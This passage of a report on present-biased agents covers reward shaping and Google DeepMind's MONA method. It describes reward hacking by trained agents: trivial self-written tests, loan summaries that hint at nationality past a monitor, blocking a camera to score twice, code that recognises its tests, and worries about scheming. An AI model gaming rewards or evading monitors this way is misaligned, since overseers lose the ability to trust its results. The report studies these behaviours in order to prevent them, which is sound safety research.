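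The test could use an agent that earns points on a long project. At step 100, the agent can write checks of its work. Each check immediately deducts points but adds a fixed amount to the final score, and the deduction for a further check rises in proportion to the number already written. At step 1, the researcher asks the agent how many checks it wants to write at step 100 and how many it expects to write. With δ = 1, β is the number it writes divided by the number it wanted, and β̂ is its forecast divided by the number it wanted.

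| Wanted | Forecast | Written | β | β̂ | Type of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | Unbiased |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Sophisticated |
| 20 | 16 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Partially naive |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 1 | Naive |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 | Unbiased, but values checks less |

An agent might write fewer checks because it has found them less useful than expected. To rule this out, the researcher can ask at step 100 how many checks it would write at step 200. New information would lower both this number and the number for step 100, while present bias would lower only the number for step 100. The researcher should also repeat the test many times with different wording, because a model's answers vary by chance and with the order of the options.

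The test is easier to run on a model than on a person in one respect. Making a forecast can change the later choice, but a researcher can copy the agent's session, ask for the forecast in one copy and observe the choice in the other. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko copied finished sessions this way to ask agents how long they had worked.

It is harder to find a reward that matters to the model when it arrives. If the points influence the model's choices only because the prompt tells it to care about them, the test measures the time preferences of a character the model is playing. Researchers could instead train an agent on tasks in which both the immediate points and the final score count as reward, then test it on new tasks of the same kind. The result would describe that agent and its training, and might not apply to the same model in a conversation about money.

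## How can long-horizon behaviour be rewarded in a short-sighted agent?

A developer whose agent gives too little weight to a final reward could make that reward larger, but this works badly if the agent is very short-sighted. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step costs the agent 1, and a reward of 200 arrives at the end. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 starts the task, because at the first step the discounted reward is worth 73 and the discounted costs add up to 63. At γ = 0.98, the reward is worth 27 and the costs 43, so the agent doesn't start. At γ = 0.9, the developer would have to offer about 376,000, and a myopic agent (γ = 0) wouldn't start for any reward.

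These agents are impatient but consistent. A present-biased agent may instead start a task and stop partway, as in the gym example. Rewarding progress can help both kinds of agent. In the graph models, the best milestone rewards were hard to find because the principal wanted to pay as little as possible and could not take rewards back. A developer training a policy has neither constraint, since the reward is only a number and can be negative, so a much simpler solution is available.

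### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A careless bonus can make things worse. If a gym offers 2 for joining, joining costs 1 and members may rejoin as often as they like, the best plan may be to join and quit forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in reward shaping to bonuses that break a simple rule. Under the rule, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

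γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the gain if it goes back. If the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, the discounted total of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the additions don't change the ranking of policies. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a wrong policy look best in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

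The terms cancel only under exponential discounting. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, the agent gives the first shaping reward full weight and multiplies the later ones by an extra factor of β, which leaves an extra (1 − β)γΦ(s₁). Shaping can therefore change what a present-biased agent does. That is useful if the agent would otherwise behave badly, but the designer has to choose the potential carefully.

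### The best potential

Let V*(s) be the highest long-run value that any policy can achieve from state s, using the designer's γ. It satisfies

V*(s) = the maximum of r + γV*(s′) over all actions.

If the designer sets Φ equal to V*, each step pays

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

For the best action, the first two terms add up to V*(s), so the step pays exactly 0. Every worse action pays less than 0. (If chance affects the next state, this is true on average.)

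An agent that always acts optimally gets 0 at every step, and no step can pay more. A mistake therefore costs something immediately, and the agent cannot make up the loss later. This is enough to determine what each type of agent does:

- A myopic agent picks the highest immediate payment, which is the optimal action.
- A precommitted agent can't find a plan worth more than 0, so it plans to act optimally throughout and does so.
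- A naive agent makes the same plan at every step and has no reason to abandon it.
- A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last step. Its last self acts optimally, so the self before has nothing to guard against and also acts optimally, and so on back to the start.

The argument holds for any agent that gives positive weight to the present step and no negative weight to later ones. It doesn't depend on the value of β, or even on the weights being quasi-hyperbolic.

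In the gym example, the long-run value is 13 at the start, 14 after joining and 30 after exercising. With δ = 1, the payments are:

| Step | Original reward | Addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | 14 − 13 | 0 |
| Go home instead of joining | 0 | 0 − 13 | −13 |
| Exercise | −16 | 30 − 14 | 0 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | 0 − 14 | −14 |
| Receive the benefit | 30 | 0 − 30 | 0 |

The naive agent that used to waste its fee now exercises, and so does the sophisticated agent that used to stay at home. The additions bring the benefit forward by giving the agent 16 when it exercises, which exactly covers the effort, and taking back 30 when the benefit arrives.

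### When the designer's estimates are wrong

A designer who knows V* has already solved the task. In practice, the potential is an estimate, and how much an error matters depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A present-biased agent values a step at

r + γ[(1 − β)Φ(s′) + βV(s′)] − Φ(s),

where V(s′) is the long-run value that the agent itself expects from the next state. The square brackets contain a weighted average of the designer's estimate and the agent's own forecast. An unbiased agent (β = 1) relies entirely on its own forecast, and a myopic agent, which behaves as if β were 0, relies entirely on the designer's estimate.

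Suppose the designer thinks that having exercised is worth 10 instead of 30, but has the other two values right. All the agents still join. At the second step, the reward for exercising is −16 + 10 − 14 = −20 and the reward for going home is −14, so the myopic agent goes home and wastes the fee. A patient agent also counts the reward at the last step, which is now 30 − 10 = 20. It expects a total of 0 from exercising, so it exercises.

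The present-biased agent with β = 1/2 counts the last 20 as 10, so exercising is worth −10 to it and it exercises too. It would do so as long as the designer's estimate was above 2. That threshold rises to 12.5 for an agent with β = 0.2 and to 16 for a myopic agent. The more short-sighted the agent, the more its behaviour depends on the designer's estimate.

### Shaped rewards for people

A group of psychologists and computer scientists has tried the same construction on people. In their first experiment, 186 participants flew an imaginary plane between six towns. Each flight made a profit or a loss, and the best route included several losses. Participants who saw only the true payoffs lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw payoffs shaped with V* gained a median of 5. A potential based on rough estimates helped less. A bonus for heading towards the most profitable town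 broke the rule and did not help significantly.

A later experiment was closer to everyday procrastination. Participants had five writing assignments and earned $20 if they finished all five by a distant deadline. Some saw points beside each assignment, which reflected how much closer it would bring them to the $20. In this group, 85 percent finished everything, compared with 56 percent of participants who saw no points or the same number for every assignment. The points mostly helped people to start. They raised the share who finished the first assignment from 60 to 87 percent, and about 95 percent of those who finished one went on to finish all five in both groups.

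The researchers then added a second project that took as much work as the $20 project but paid only $1. Eleven percent of participants with shaped points spent time on it, compared with 33 percent of those without points and 42 percent of those whose points depended only on task length. Points for length rewarded effort regardless of its value. But the shaped points did not significantly raise the share who finished the $20 project.

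These results fit the theory, but present bias may not explain them. The flight task was hard to plan, so a person with no present bias could still have missed the best route. Points may help because they remove the need to plan or because earning them is immediately satisfying, and only the second effect directly offsets present bias. The experiments did not measure β, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

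### Short sight on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend short sight as a safety measure, whereas this report has so far treated it as a defect to work around. They address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and then do what the sensor would have detected. A human may not recognise such a plan while it is under way.

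MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the policy learns to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The training algorithm ignores all rewards from later steps, so γ is 0. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from the optimisation.

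The approval acts as the potential of the next state. The missing −Φ(s) doesn't affect which action is best, because it is the same for every action available in s. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal long-run value of the next state, the myopic policy is optimal for the original reward. But if that reward is flawed, its optimal policy may be a hack, and this approval would then teach the agent to hack. MONA is safer only if the overseer's estimates differ from the values that ordinary training would find. The dependence on the designer's beliefs that was a drawback in the gym example is therefore intentional in MONA.

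The main theorem uses a diagram with arrows from each action, state and reward to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward the agent maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from today's action through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, the agent maximises only today's reward and approval, so it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of today's action.

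### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods had the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the model learned about the first.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, so its code could return the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. On average over ten training runs per method, the ordinary agent scored higher than the MONA agent on the tests it wrote itself and lower on a separate set of good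 tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a made-up loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4, and MONA scored roughly that. The ordinary agent scored close to 1 while almost never triggering the monitor, because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but MONA's did not.

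The monitor did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still only hinted at it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both in. The task lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5 and delivering the second box always increases the total reward. The researchers used the long-run value of a policy that delivers one box and stops as the approval.

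*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data from a version with neural networks, the ordinary agent hacked the task by blocking the camera and scoring twice in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The agent trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of cases. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always hacked at the start of training, so its benefit doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

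Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to vary how far the agent looked ahead. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, as the weighted average above would suggest. But with a longer horizon, it was also more likely to hack. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good results without hacking.

Unlike the fully myopic agent, those in-between agents can be time-inconsistent, because their planning window moves forward with every step, as it did for the agent in an earlier section that never collected its prize. Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which looking one step further ahead lowers the total reward from 91 to −91, because the agent now sees a tempting reward but not the loss that follows it.

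### Hacks that remain

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues report that, in the programming task, their agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, although a penalty for long code meant that this brought no net gain in reward. They argue that one-step hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones and usually do less damage, if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

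Multi-step hacks can also return if the approval depends on an action's outcome. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. The approval therefore has to be based on whether an action looks useful to the overseer before anyone knows the result.

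In Farquhar and colleagues' ranking, the safest approval is based on whether the action would help the overseers finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better to base approval on how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Asking a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans but is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score and so raise the approval without telling the overseer why.

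### Rewards for long agent tasks

Developers who train language models on long tasks can score the final outcome, the individual steps or both. An outcome score is often easy to obtain, for example by running a finished program, but it doesn't show which of the many steps deserve credit. Scoring individual steps, known as process supervision, gives more detailed feedback. Researchers including Uesato, Lightman and their co-authors have developed this method for mathematical problems.

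Step scores do not make an agent myopic. As Farquhar and colleagues describe the usual practice, the algorithm still adds up the scores of later steps, so the agent learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final score. Their own ordinary agents had step scores and hacked anyway. What the score measures and how far back the algorithm carries it are separate choices:

| Basis of the score | Algorithm adds up later scores | Algorithm uses only the current score |
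|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Can learn multi-step hacks | Learns only from the last step |
| Overseer's judgement of each step | Can still learn multi-step hacks | MONA |
| Step scores calculated from outcomes | Can learn multi-step hacks | Multi-step hacks can return |

The last row matters because human judgement of every step is expensive, so several methods generate step scores automatically from outcomes. These scores are closer to V*, so they are good for teaching a short-sighted agent to earn the reward as written but offer poor protection if the reward is flawed.

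A step can also be longer than a single click or word. One suggestion in the discussion below the blog post is to let an agent that uses a computer take perhaps 100 small actions per step. A task of 1,000 clicks would then need ten judgements instead of 1,000. The agent could plan freely within each step, including planning a hack, so the best step is the longest one the overseer can still evaluate reliably.

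Another commenter worried that the agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. The reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table, where an inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu but would then see the mistake and approve going back. On this view, the agent would be inefficient but not useless. That seems plausible when mistakes are visible and reversible. It is less reassuring for a research project, where an early mistake may look like progress for weeks.

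### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise it. Whether it also does worse at what the designers want depends on how well the reward measures that. In the programming task, MONA did better on the separate tests. In Go, where the reward is simply winning, it would probably do worse. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

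An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the true value of letting an expert take over after the current step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. For example, if an expert who has joined the gym exercises only half of the time, having joined is worth 7 under the expert's policy, but having exercised is still worth 30. The myopic agent compares −16 + 30 with 0 and exercises every time. The guarantee requires accurate values, so it does not cover the agent whose designer valued having exercised at 10, because no policy makes that state worth 10.

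Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough for those.

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution of the intended task, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance that an action was part of intended behaviour and the other the chance that it was part of a hack. The best run produced no hacking, but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has hardly any chance to hack. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the results come from a single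 run. Longer training might restore the agent's performance or bring the hacking back.

### Does myopic training produce a myopic agent?

The incentive theorem describes what the training rewards, but the trained agent may still care about the future. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. MONA relies on something similar, since it is meant to produce useful long-term behaviour.

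Ngo objected in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) that an agent could learn to choose actions an overseer considers useful in the long run by coming to care about the long run itself. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such an agent might take a single step that commits its later selves to its own goals. The training gives it no reason to do so, but the kind of agent that does well in training might do it anyway. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* that short episodes designed to teach long-term optimisation can, like long episodes, make a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond its training episodes.

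Ngo also questions whether approval is any easier to provide than reward. If the overseer can score every available action perfectly, a designer can subtract the score of the best action from the score of the chosen one. The result is 0 for the best action and negative for the others, as with the V* potential, so a far-sighted agent would behave well too and myopia would be unnecessary.

The case for myopia therefore depends on approval being imperfect. Suppose an overseer overrates one useless action by 1 point, but only in an odd situation that the agent must give up 3 points to reach. A far-sighted agent that could then repeat the action 100 times would gain 97 points by going there. A myopic agent would not give up the 3 points, so it would make the mistake only if it was already in that situation. Defenders of myopic training argue more generally that small errors in approval are much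 less likely to encourage disastrous plans than small errors in a long-term reward.

Hubinger has defended myopic training in the special case of imitation. If training scores a model only by how closely its output matches the overseer's, a manipulative answer gets no reward for its effects on the world. Critics reply that the easiest way to imitate a far-sighted overseer may be to learn to think like one. Both sides largely agree that an agent whose thinking was truly myopic would be safer in some respects, but they disagree about whether myopic training is likely to produce one.

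The MONA experiments can't settle whether the trained agents are myopic. They measured only whether agents hacked the reward in the tasks they had trained on, and small networks in a grid have little capacity to form goals of their own. A more direct test would give a MONA-trained language model the choice of an action that the overseer would rate slightly lower but that would give the model more control over later steps. A myopic agent should not choose it. The test would need situations unlike those in training, because a model can produce a far-sighted answer by habit.

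### Where the comparison with contracts fails

The additions in the gym example resemble a loan. Suppose the designer drops the charge of 13 for staying at home, because that charge would deter people from signing up. A member then receives 14 on joining and 16 on exercising, and pays back 30 when the benefit arrives. The designer breaks even, and every type of agent would join and exercise. With people, however, someone has to collect the 30, and a member could take the money and disappear. A lender who feared this would not offer the deal.

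A policy in training cannot quit or refuse to take part, so the participation constraint, which shaped nearly every contract in the earlier sections, no longer applies. The developer doesn't have to make the task look attractive at the start, and can penalize the agent for not doing it.

The developer also has no reason to withhold reward. Lenders and employers gain when a naive agent never collects a promised reward, but a developer loses nothing by giving reward in training. The more likely danger is that the agent gains from the developer's mistakes about its behaviour, which is the reverse of an exploitative contract. A reward-hacking agent, for example, earns reward when the developer wrongly expects good test results to mean good code.

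The deepest difference is that training changes the agent's preferences, whereas a contract takes its β and δ as given and changes only what it pays for each choice. In training, the developer sets γ, and each reward adjusts the network so that some actions become more likely. A worker may stop working for a bonus once it is withdrawn, but a trained policy normally goes on acting after the rewards have ended. The developer therefore needs to know what preferences the agent has acquired and whether they will carry over to new situations. Showing that an incentive constraint held during training doesn't establish either.
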